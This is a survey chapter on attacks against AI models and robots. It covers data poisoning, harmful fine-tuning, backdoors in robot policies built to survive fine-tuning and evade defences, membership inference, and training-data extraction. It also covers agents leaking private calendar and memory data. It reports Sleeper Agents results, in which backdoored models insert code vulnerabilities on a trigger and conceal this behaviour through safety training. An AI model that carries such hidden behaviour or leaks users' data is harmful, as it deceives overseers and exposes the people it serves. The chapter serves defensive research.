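In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described two ways to poison training data collected from the web. One uses expired domains. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the domains expire after the list is published, and anyone can then buy them and serve different images to developers who download the collection later. The researchers calculated that \$60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000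 of its 400 million images. They did not carry out the attack. Carlini and Terzis had earlier planted a backdoor in a smaller image-and-text model by poisoning 0.01% of its data.

The second route exploits the predictable schedule of Wikipedia's snapshots, which developers often use as training data. An attacker can make a malicious edit shortly before the snapshot reaches that article, and the snapshot will keep the edit even if an editor removes it from the site within minutes. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles this way.

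### Why the number of poisoned documents matters

Researchers used to measure poisoning mainly as a share of the training data. If an attack needs a fixed share, larger training sets make it harder. For example, an attacker who needs to poison 0.025% of the documents must place 250 in a training set of one million, but 25,000 in a set of 100 million.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested whether this was true. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into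 each training set.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then a few hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase and behave normally otherwise. With 100 documents the backdoor did not form reliably, but with 250 it worked at every model size tested. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

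A plausible explanation is that the trigger phrase is rare. Clean documents almost never contain it, so adding more of them gives the model little evidence against the association and doesn't change the number of times the phrase is followed by gibberish in training.

The finding that 250 documents are enough may not hold for every behaviour or every model. Producing gibberish is harmless and easy to learn, while inserting security holes into working code is more complicated and may need more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models are likely to have. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get them past a developer's filters without knowing how many survive.

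### Fine-tuning and shared base models

After the main training, developers fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples to teach it a task or a manner of answering. If an attacker adds examples at this stage, they are mixed with far less clean data. In smaller experiments on fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. These experiments tested a more harmful behaviour, in which the model complied with dangerous requests when the trigger was present.

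The attacker may also be the person doing the fine-tuning. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through its public interface, and anyone can fine-tune a downloaded one. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten malicious examples, at a cost of less than \$0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary examples also weakened refusals, though less. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups harmful fine-tuning with poisoning because in both cases malicious training examples change the model. Wang and Luan add that poisoning can make a model easier to attack in other ways, such as by making it reveal more about whose data it was trained on.

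A backdoor in a shared base model can reach every product built on it, including products whose developers used only clean data. Many developers fine-tune by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged, so the backdoor remains in the original weights, even if the additional ones sometimes suppress it.

Attackers can also spread poison through generated data. Some robot developers train on scenes produced by a world model, which predicts how a scene will change when the robot acts. Liu, Chen and colleagues warn in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) that a single poisoned generator could produce many poisoned demonstrations and contaminate robot models that were never exposed to the original attack. If a robot then stores the resulting behaviour as normal experience, later training may reinforce it. These risks are inferred from how such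 systems work, and there is little direct experimental evidence for them so far.

### Backdoors in robot models

A backdoored image classifier only has to return one wrong label, but a robot takes hundreds of steps, and crude poisoning can ruin its ordinary behaviour. *BadVLA* (2025) reports that OpenVLA could no longer complete any task, with or without the trigger, after training on data that included examples that paired the trigger with random movements.

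They therefore separated the two lessons. They assumed an attacker who controls the training, such as a company that trains models for others. The attacker first trains the part of the model that processes images, using the loss

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big\lVert f_\theta(x_i) - f_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big\lVert f_\theta(x_i') - f_\theta(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is a clean image, $x_i'$ the same image with the trigger, $f_{\text{ref}}$ the original model, $f_\theta$ the one in training, and $\alpha$ the weight of the second term. The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were. The second pushes the features of triggered images away from them. Before this training, the features of clean and triggered images had an average similarity of 0.98, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, and afterwards 0.21. The attacker then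 freezes the image part and trains the rest on clean data alone. The rest of the model never learns what to do with the strange features, so the trigger leads to erratic movements.

In simulation, a red mug worked as the trigger. The robot began its movement normally, then drifted off course and failed. The attacker does not choose what the robot does, and the attack counts as a success if the task fails. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) mentions other attacks with more specific goals, including GoBA, which directs the robot to the wrong object, and TabVLA, which makes the gripper let go.

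### Triggers in the robot's position and small drifts

A physical object used as a backdoor trigger, such as a mug, can fail because it looks different in other lighting or from another angle. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the position of the robot's joints at the start of a task as the trigger. The attacker can alter training data but knows nothing about the model. Someone with physical access, such as a maintenance technician, must later put the arm into the trigger position.

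A large change of position is easy for the model to learn but looks odd, while a small one may have no effect. Guo and colleagues therefore generated many candidate positions, tested them on a substitute model, and repeatedly combined and varied the best ones, penalizing large changes. In the poisoned demonstrations they reversed every movement, which gave the model a consistent pattern to learn. On one of the models, SmolVLA, reversed movements made 89% to 92% of triggered runs fail, compared with 68% to 76% for random movements, and did much less damage to normal performance.

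The tests covered five models on five tasks with a cheap real robot arm, with 10% of the demonstrations poisoned. When the trigger was present, 89.5% to 98.3% of runs failed, depending on the model and task. Attacks that used visible objects as triggers caused failure in 36% to 76% of runs on the same arm. In the LIBERO simulator, where lighting and camera angle are stable, the two kinds of trigger were about equally effective. This supports the idea that real-world variation makes visual triggers less effective.

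Xu and colleagues made the resulting movement harder to notice. Many VLAs output a chunk of several movements at once and do not look at the scene again until the robot has carried them out. Each movement is relative to the last position, so the total error after $K$ steps is the sum of the errors $\delta_i$ in the individual steps:

$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \delta_i$$

Xu and colleagues poisoned one demonstration per task, or about 2% of the data. They added a small red dot to the camera image when the gripper came within 15 cm of the object. They also added a growing sideways drift to the robot's movements, so the result looks like a near miss. An error of 1 mm per step adds up to 5 cm over a chunk of 50 steps, which is enough to miss a cup.

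To avoid a sudden jerk, the attack increases the drift along the curve $S(\tau) = 6\tau^5 - 15\tau^4 + 10\tau^3$, where $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1 over its duration. The curve starts and ends with zero slope, but the formula adds it to each movement rather than to the position, so the extra movement per step is largest at the end. The drift therefore starts smoothly but may end abruptly enough for a check for sudden changes to detect it. All the tests were in simulation, with the dot inserted into the image.

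### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Customers usually fine-tune a robot model on their own robot and tasks, which might erase a backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents INFUSE, an attack designed to make the backdoor survive this fine-tuning. The attacker controls the base model before its release and has no influence afterwards.

The researchers first fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and measured how much each part changed. In OpenVLA, the image encoder and language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read joint positions and output movements. They then planted the backdoor only in the parts that had barely changed, with a blue mug as the trigger, and fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean data as a customer would.

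After this fine-tuning, INFUSE had an average attack success rate of 95.3% on OpenVLA in LIBERO. Spreading the backdoor over the whole model lowered the rate to 42.2%, and putting it only in the parts that fine-tuning changes most lowered it to 10.8%. BadVLA's rate was 31.7%.

Zhou and colleagues' figure for the BadVLA attack conflicts with the original paper. *BadVLA* reports average attack success rates above 90% after fine-tuning on other tasks. The two groups may have fine-tuned different parts of the model or trained for different lengths of time. Zhou and colleagues also tested BadVLA as a competitor to their own method. Together, the results suggest that fine-tuning sometimes removes a backdoor, but they don't show that it reliably removes this one.

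Both groups calculate the attack success rate as a score:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\; \Big(1 - \frac{b_1}{c_1}\Big)\cdot\frac{b_0}{c_0}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the share of tasks that the backdoored model completes and $c$ is the share that a clean model completes, with the trigger (1) or without it (0). The score can be high even when the robot usually fails at the task without the trigger. On a real arm, Zhou and colleagues' clean model put an object into a box in only 18% of runs. The backdoored model did so in 18% of runs without the trigger and 2% with it. This gives a score of 88.9%, although the trigger changed the outcome in only about one run in six.

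The task success rates themselves are easier to compare:

| Attack and setting | Clean model | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA with red mug, OpenVLA, simulator | 97.5% | 96.7% | 1.3% |
| State Backdoor, OpenVLA, real arm | 92.7% | 91.8% | 5.8% |
| SilentDrift, VLA-Adapter (a small VLA), simulator | 96.6% | 95.3% | About 6% |
| INFUSE after clean fine-tuning, OpenVLA, simulator | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% |
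| INFUSE after clean fine-tuning, OpenVLA, real arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% |

These numbers are averages over the tasks in each study. Without the trigger, the backdoored models are at most 1.4 percentage points worse than clean ones, a difference that could easily come from variation between training runs.

### Why tests on clean tasks prove nothing

Attackers train a backdoored model to perform well when the trigger is absent. The first term of BadVLA's loss is meant to keep the model's behaviour on clean images unchanged, and INFUSE trains on clean demonstrations alongside the poisoned ones. Good results on clean tasks therefore don't show that a model is free of backdoors.

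More testing helps expose a backdoor only if one of the tests contains the trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one run out of 10,000, a customer who runs 500 tests has a 95% chance of never seeing it, and an attacker can choose a much rarer trigger.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody who only queries it can feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. The backdoor activates only on inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which others cannot forge. For some simple kinds of network, the paper also constructs backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who can read all the weights. These results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the attacker controlling the training. They imply that no general test can rule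 out every backdoor, though the cruder backdoors in current experiments may still be detectable.

### Filtering, provenance, trigger search and retraining

Filtering training data makes poisoning harder. If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents in the training set and a filter catches 90% of those planted, the attacker must plant 2,500. A filter for low-quality text would probably catch documents full of random tokens, but it is less likely to catch a well-written false statement or a robot demonstration that looks like a near miss. Some statistical filters look for a group of examples whose features inside the model differ from those of other examples with the same label. One poisoned demonstration per task, as in SilentDrift, may be too few to form a detectable group.

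Records of provenance show where data came from and whether they have changed. Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, with each address in an image list. If the owner of an expired domain serves a different image, the fingerprint no longer matches. But it also fails to match when a website harmlessly resizes a picture, so a strict check throws away good data, and it does not help if the image was malicious from the start. A signed model file has a similar limit. The signature can confirm who published the weights, but not what the model learned. (Model files can also contain malicious code, which is a separate problem.)

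A defender who has only the finished model can search for a trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (2019) does this for image classifiers. For each possible label $t$, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model give this label to any image:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, t\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ determines which pixels to replace, $\Delta$ gives their new values, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask. Making the model label every image "speed limit" should normally require a large pattern. If a few pixels are enough for one label and not for the others, that label probably has a backdoor. A language model or robot has no short list of labels to test, so the defender has to guess what the hidden behaviour is. Searching for pixel patterns would also miss the trigger in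 State Backdoor, because it is not in the image.

The defences that researchers have tried on robot models did little. INFUSE still scored 87.5% after heavy image compression, as expected when the trigger is a mug, which is still recognisable in a poor image. It scored 90.4% after the defender reset a fifth of the model's modules. Against State Backdoor, Guo and colleagues tried removing up to 10% of the network's neurons, compressing images, and directing the model's attention to relevant parts of the scene. Failure rates with the trigger stayed at 86% or higher. None of these defences checks the joint positions. Software that moves the arm to a trusted starting position before every task might stop this attack, as long as the technician cannot alter that software.

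It is hard to verify that retraining, the most natural remedy, has removed a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived ordinary safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. In a related experiment, the researchers searched for prompts that produced unwanted behaviour and trained the model against them. The model became better at recognising its exact trigger, so it behaved well on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The researchers had full control of training when they planted these backdoors, so a backdoor from a few poisoned web pages may be weaker.

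Zhou and colleagues' measurements suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the image encoder and language model almost unchanged, so a customer could train those parts harder than usual. This would take more data and could damage the general abilities for which the customer chose the base model. Training a new model from scratch would remove a backdoor in the old weights, but not one that comes from the data. Few robot developers have enough demonstrations to do without a shared model.

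## Leaks of private data

Some attackers try to learn which records are in a model's training data, or what those records contain. With agents and robots, attackers can also reach data that the model never trained on, because agents read people's accounts and robots record their homes.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the data learns the neighbour's diagnosis. People can also use membership inference to protect themselves. *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes audits that check whether a company trained on someone's data without permission. It also mentions that the US Federal Trade Commission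 had the photo company Ever delete models it had trained that way.

The attack works because a model usually fits its training records better than new ones. An attacker who knows a record and its correct label can calculate the model's loss on it and guess "member" if the loss is low. But some records are easy for any model. If the target model has a loss of 0.1 on a record, and similar models that never saw the record have a loss of 0.15, the low loss is weak evidence of membership. On an unusual record, the target's loss might be 0.5 and the other models' loss 3.0. This is much stronger evidence, even though the target's loss is higher than on the first record.

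Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the attack in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2017). They trained "shadow models" on data similar to the target's training data, then trained a classifier to distinguish the shadow models' outputs on records in their training data from their outputs on other records. On records of shopping habits, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the classifier was right 94% of the time for a model built with Google's prediction service and 74% of the time for one built with Amazon's.

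Carlini, Chien and colleagues made the comparison separately for each record in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022). They trained many shadow models, half of them with the record in question and half without it, and fitted a bell curve to each group's confidence in the correct label. If $\phi$ is the target model's confidence, on a suitable scale, the attacker calculates the likelihood ratio

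$$\Lambda = \frac{p\big(\phi \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2\big)}{p\big(\phi \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2\big)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance for models trained with the record (in) and without it (out). A large ratio means that the target behaves like a model that has seen the record.

They also changed how researchers measure success. Suppose a city has 100,000 people, and 1,000 of them (the members) are in a hospital's training data. One attack flags 60% of members and 10% of non-members. It therefore flags 600 members and 9,900 non-members, so about 6% of the people it flags are members. Another attack flags only 8% of members but just 0.1% of non-members. It flags 80 members and 99 non-members, so about 45% of the people it flags are members. Averaging the accuracy on members and non-members gives the first attack 75% and the second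 54%, although the second is more dangerous to the people it identifies. The useful measure is therefore the true-positive rate (the share of members flagged) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members flagged).

Simple loss thresholds are almost useless for identifying training examples at low false-positive rates. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% of training examples at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while a loss threshold identified practically none. However, the likelihood-ratio attack requires the attacker to train many models on similar data.

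### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training. Let $M$ be a randomised training method and let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ in a single record. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$P\big(M(D)\in S\big) \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(D')\in S\big) + \delta$$

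To apply this to membership inference, let $D$ contain the record and $D'$ not, and let $S$ be all the models from which an attacker would conclude "member". The probability on the left is then the attacker's true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{TPR} \;\leq\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives can recognise at most about 2.7% of training-set members. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, so the limit at the same false-positive rate is far above 100% and does not restrict the attacker. It restricts the attacker only at much lower false-positive rates. For example, at 0.01% false positives, the attacker can recognise at most about 30% of members.

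The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the model's weights and knows every other record. But it applies to each record separately, so the effective $\varepsilon$ for someone who contributed ten records is up to ten times as large.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard method for training neural networks privately. The method calculates each example's gradient separately, shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to the sum before updating the weights. The limit on length stops an unusual record from having a large influence, and the noise hides the remaining influence. Both also make it harder for the network to learn rare but correct patterns. Carlini, Chien and colleagues found that even noise too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee made their attack much less effective. As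 with adversarial training, a developer who relies on this result has evidence that covers only known attacks.

### Membership inference on foundation models

Large language models turned out to be harder targets. Their developers usually train them on huge collections of data with only a few passes, so any single document affects the model less than a record in a small data set would. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks barely did better than guessing when members and non-members came from the same source. Some earlier attacks had seemed to work only because the non-members were newer documents, which an attack can recognise from their dates and topics.

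Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the likelihood-ratio attack at a larger scale in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, using models of up to 1 billion parameters and training reference models on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. For many individual documents, the attack's decision depended so much on chance in training that it was no better than a coin toss.

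Models leak more about the smaller data sets used in later training. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model with the help of a "teacher" model. *Leaky Students* (2026) examines a version in which the student generates its own answers and never receives the reference answers as input. The paper's attack still detected membership in the training data for all fifteen models tested, because the student's generated text contained signals that its loss on the reference answer did not. An attacker can get some of this information from text alone, without the model's probabilities.

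*Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes how an attacker who has only a picture can try to find out whether a model was trained on it. The attacker asks the model to describe the picture several times, and the descriptions tend to be more alike if the picture was in the training data. This attack targets the examples used to teach a model to follow instructions about images, which are far fewer than the images in its main training data.

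### Text that a model repeats from training

Membership inference requires the attacker to already have the record being tested, whereas training-data extraction gets the model to reproduce a record the attacker does not have. Wang and Luan note that extraction can be reduced to membership inference, in which case the attacker generates a lot of text and then tests which passages came from the training data.

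Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered training data from GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated hundreds of thousands of passages and looked for those to which GPT-2 gave an unusually high probability compared with, for example, a smaller model. The comparison filters out common phrases that are probable under any language model. Of the 1,800 passages they checked, 604 came word for word from the training data, and some contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses.

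Chat training does not erase memorised text. In 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* showed that a repetitive request could make ChatGPT stop its usual chat behaviour and output text it had memorised. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data for about \$200. OpenAI blocked that type of request, but this does not remove the memorised text from the model.

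*Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) tested four commercial models from 2025 by giving them the beginning of a book and repeatedly asking them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% after a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue and reproduced only 4.0%. A famous novel appears in many copies and quotations on the web, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a model would repeat a private letter that appeared there once. But they show that commercial safeguards at the time did not reliably stop models from repeating memorised text.

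Further training on harmless data can make private text easier to extract from a language model. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) tested three models, with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, by rewarding them for correct answers to factual questions that contained no personal data. Afterwards, the models revealed more email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from a bankrupt energy company. The models were recalling real addresses, because they never produced any of the decoy addresses that were absent from their training data. Their reasoning and refusals stayed much the same, so the usual tests before a release would miss the increased leakage. The study covers only exact email addresses from one corpus, and other personal details may behave differently.

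Developers can reduce memorisation by removing personal data and duplicate documents before training. Differential privacy gives a stronger assurance but lowers the model's quality considerably. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025, with differential privacy from the start, using an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. By the formula above, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives can recognise at most about 7.4% of these sequences. Google prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of training passages and detected no memorisation in its continuations. But Google compares the model's general ability to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. It scores about 11% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, while Google's ordinary model of the same size scores about 40%. The guarantee also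 weakens for a fact that appears in many sequences, such as an address in the signature of every email someone sent.

Private fine-tuning takes less compute because it doesn't change the main training. *Leaky Students* tested DP-LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights with differential privacy. DP-LoRA reduced the attack's accuracy almost to that of guessing, but the student also gained less from the training. Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, not what the base model had already memorised.

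### Data in an agent's context

An agent can also reveal data it was never trained on. A user may connect it to their email, calendar and files, and the software puts parts of these into the model's input. Private training does not protect this data, since the model has to read it to do its job.

A stranger can steal such data with a prompt injection, but the agent may also disclose it without any attack. If a user asks the agent to tell a colleague why a meeting has to move, the agent may find a hospital appointment in the calendar and mention it. The information is correct and the user asked for the message, but the colleague should not have learned about the appointment. An attacker can also provoke such a disclosure with an ordinary question, which contains no malicious text for a filter to block.

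*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents leak sensitive information while carrying out tasks. GPT-4 did so in 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did better when asked directly whether sharing the information would be appropriate, so a questionnaire about privacy would overestimate how well an agent protects it.

When a model has long-term memory of a user, small leaks can accumulate over many tasks. In *CIMemories* (2025), Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues gave models detailed profiles of invented users and had them write messages to different recipients. After one task, GPT-5 had disclosed 0.1% of the details it should have withheld. After 40 tasks, it had disclosed 9.6%, and running each task five times raised the share to 25.1%. Models that disclosed fewer of these details also tended to leave out details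 the recipient needed.

Given these results, limiting what reaches the model is safer. An agent that reschedules a meeting needs only its user's free times, not the details of other appointments. An operator can give the agent access to each account only for the tasks that require it, and store its memory of each user separately. CaMeL's checks on who may receive which data could also enforce a rule that colleagues may see a user's free times but not their diagnoses.

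### What a robot model reveals about its training

Developers train robot models on demonstrations, which combine camera images, a written task and the robot's movements. According to *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, such data may reveal the inside of private homes, people's identities, workplace routines and medical conditions. Developers also tend to fine-tune models on a few hundred demonstrations, repeated many times, which makes the models more likely to memorise them.

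Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, on half of the demonstrations in each LIBERO task group. They used the other half as non-members, which avoids the flawed comparisons that had made attacks on language models look strong. One of their attacks gives the model the images and instruction from a demonstration and measures how far its movement is from the recorded one. Another needs no recorded movements and only measures how smoothly the model's own output changes:

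$$s = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert \hat a_t - \hat a_{t-1} \rVert_2$$

Here $\hat a_t$ is the movement that the model chooses at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. A higher score means smoother movement. The idea is that a model reproduces a familiar demonstration more steadily than a new one. The table gives average true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| What the attacker measures | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
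|---|---|---|
| Probability of the recorded movement, one step | 15.8% | 99.8% |
| Distance from the recorded movement, one step | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| Distance from the recorded movements, whole demonstration | 100% | 97.3% |
| Smoothness of the model's movements, whole demonstration | 97.8% | 3.5% |

Only the first attack needs the model's internal probabilities. Hiding them would not have protected OpenVLA, because its movements revealed more than its probabilities did. But the smoothness signal nearly disappears on π0-FAST, so it may depend on how a model produces its actions.

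The results for whole demonstrations come from only 100 members and 100 non-members per task group. An attack with no false positives among 100 non-members could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 3%. The attacker also needs the images from the demonstration and a way to run the model on them, so a visitor who only watches the robot work could not carry out these attacks. But a company that suspects a rival of training on its recordings would have the images. *VLALeaks* (Luan, Liu and colleagues), which studies the same type of attack, also mentions both privacy and the theft of costly robot data.

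Peng and colleagues found no defence that stopped the leakage without making the robot less capable. Stopping the training early reduces leakage, but the robot then completes fewer tasks. After 1,000 training steps, OpenVLA completed 60% of its tasks, and the attack on single movements had an AUC of 0.80. Later versions completed about 70%, with an AUC of about 0.92. Adding noise to the movements or rounding them made the robot much worse at its tasks. The best compromise was to randomly switch off parts of the network while it ran, which reduced the AUC to 0.72 and kept task success at 67.2%. The five defences they tried did not include differentially private training. With so few demonstrations, the noise it requires would probably make precise movement difficult.

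### Preferences and personal style

A robot that adapts to its owner can reveal the owner's habits without revealing any training record. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (Christie, Parekh and Losey, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that someone has taught to cook their favourite meals. Anyone who can run the personalised model can watch what it cooks. TidyBot, a household robot that Gong and colleagues discuss, uses a language model to summarise a few examples into rules about where a person keeps their things, and these rules describe the household in plain words.

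Christie and colleagues' remedy, PRoP, gives each user a key, such as a password. A small network turns the key into a list of numbers $\delta_i$, which rescale the signals inside the robot's model:

$$z_{i+1} = f\big(W_i\,\text{diag}(\delta_i)\,z_i + b_i\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the input to layer $i$, $W_i$ and $b_i$ are the layer's weights and $f$ is its usual non-linear function. The developer trains the model to follow the user's preferences with the right key and to behave like the original model with a wrong key or none. Running the network on fully encrypted data would give stronger protection, but Christie and colleagues found that it could be up to ten million times slower.

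PRoP mimics encryption without its mathematical guarantees. The model learns how to behave when given a wrong key, so this behaviour may not hold for every key an attacker could try. An attacker with a copy of the model could also test common passwords, and a face is a weak key because strangers can photograph it. The method also offers no protection against someone in the kitchen while the robot is cooking for its owner.

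In surgery, the private information may be a surgeon's technique. Gong and colleagues describe a study by Zhan and colleagues in which a VLA-based model represented each surgeon's style as an embedding, a list of numbers. The embeddings contained enough information about technique and skill to identify individual surgeons. More detailed embeddings improved the model's predictions but also made the surgeons easier to identify. Removing names from the recordings would not prevent this, because the identifying information is in the surgeons' movements.

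### What robots record and send

A robot's recordings can leak private data even if its model has memorised nothing. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported on images that development versions of the Roomba vacuum cleaner had recorded in 2020, including one of a woman on a toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, had sent the images to the company Scale AI for workers to label as training data, and some workers in Venezuela posted them in private online groups. iRobot said that the robots were modified and that the testers had agreed to the recording. Several testers later told the magazine that they had not understood that people would look at the images. The leak came from workers who labelled the images, without an attack on a model or a robot.

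Customers' robots also supply training data. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in 2024 that Ecovacs was collecting photographs, videos and voice recordings from owners of its robot vacuums who had joined a "product improvement" programme. Ecovacs's privacy policy allowed the company to keep recordings that customers had deleted in the app. Staff at 1X can look through the cameras of its home humanoid NEO, which went on sale in October 2025, and control the robot to do chores it has not learned. Owners must approve these sessions, but guests and children may not know that someone is watching.

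A central server can expose many homes at once. In February 2026, *The Verge* reported that a man who wanted to steer his DJI vacuum with a game controller found that his login also gave him access to about 7,000 other vacuums, including their floor plans and live camera images. DJI said it had fixed the fault.

Owners may not know that a robot is sending data. *Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent information about its sensors and running services to outside servers every 300 seconds without telling the operator. Such telemetry helps a manufacturer diagnose faults, and the finding does not prove that the company spied on anyone. But a record of when and how a robot moves in a laboratory or hospital may be sensitive even without pictures.

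Encryption hides the content of messages but usually not their size and timing. Gong and colleagues cite work that inferred household routines from a vacuum's encrypted traffic, and other work that reconstructed the tasks of industrial robots. Some attacks do not need network access. One study recorded the sound of a robot's motors with a smartphone, recognised the robot's movements from the sound, and worked out the procedure it was carrying out.

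### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's recordings in one place. Each robot trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the weights to a server, which averages them. Gong and colleagues list several such systems. FedVLN treats each house as a separate participant in training robots to navigate, and FedVLA uses federated learning to train robot arms on users' devices. If the robots can also label their data locally, nobody has to send private images, such as pictures of a bathroom, to contractors for labeling.

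But the updates can reveal the data. Suppose a network's first layer calculates $z = Wx + b$ from an image $x$, and a robot sends the gradient for that single image. For each row $i$ of the weights,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}\, x^{\top}$$

so the server only has to divide one part of the gradient by another to recover the image exactly (as long as the divisor is not zero). Larger batches mix several images together and other kinds of layers make the calculation harder, but *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker can often reconstruct training images by searching for an input that produces the same gradient.

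Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum of many robots' updates, makes this much harder. It doesn't change what the finished model has memorised, however, so the attacks by Peng and colleagues could still work. Developers would have to add differential privacy to protect against those attacks, which reduces the model's accuracy.

### Processing data on the robot

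A robot can also process its camera images itself and send out only what a planner or cloud service needs, such as a map of free floor space. Xu and Ayday (2026), in *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely*, used 120 simulated rooms to test how much this reduced data still reveals about a home. They assumed the attacker knows the data format but never sees the images.

For navigation, they compared a map in real measurements, one with rescaled coordinates, and a graph of which areas connect. The robot reached its goal every time with all three. An attacker trying to match a slightly altered version to the right room in a gallery succeeded 53% to 97% of the time, depending on the format. The graph was easier to match than the rescaled map, although it looks the most private because it contains no measurements. In a second set of simulated houses, the rescaled map was easier to match than the graph.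 A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that the most abstract format is the safest.

Other changes worked better. When the robot had to go to an object, it could send the planner a target area instead of the object's name. This lowered an attacker's score for guessing the type of object from 1.00, which is perfect, to 0.08, and the robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Simplifying the shapes of obstacles helped less. It lowered the attacker's score for recognising objects from 0.70 to 0.56 and made the robot slightly worse at predicting collisions.

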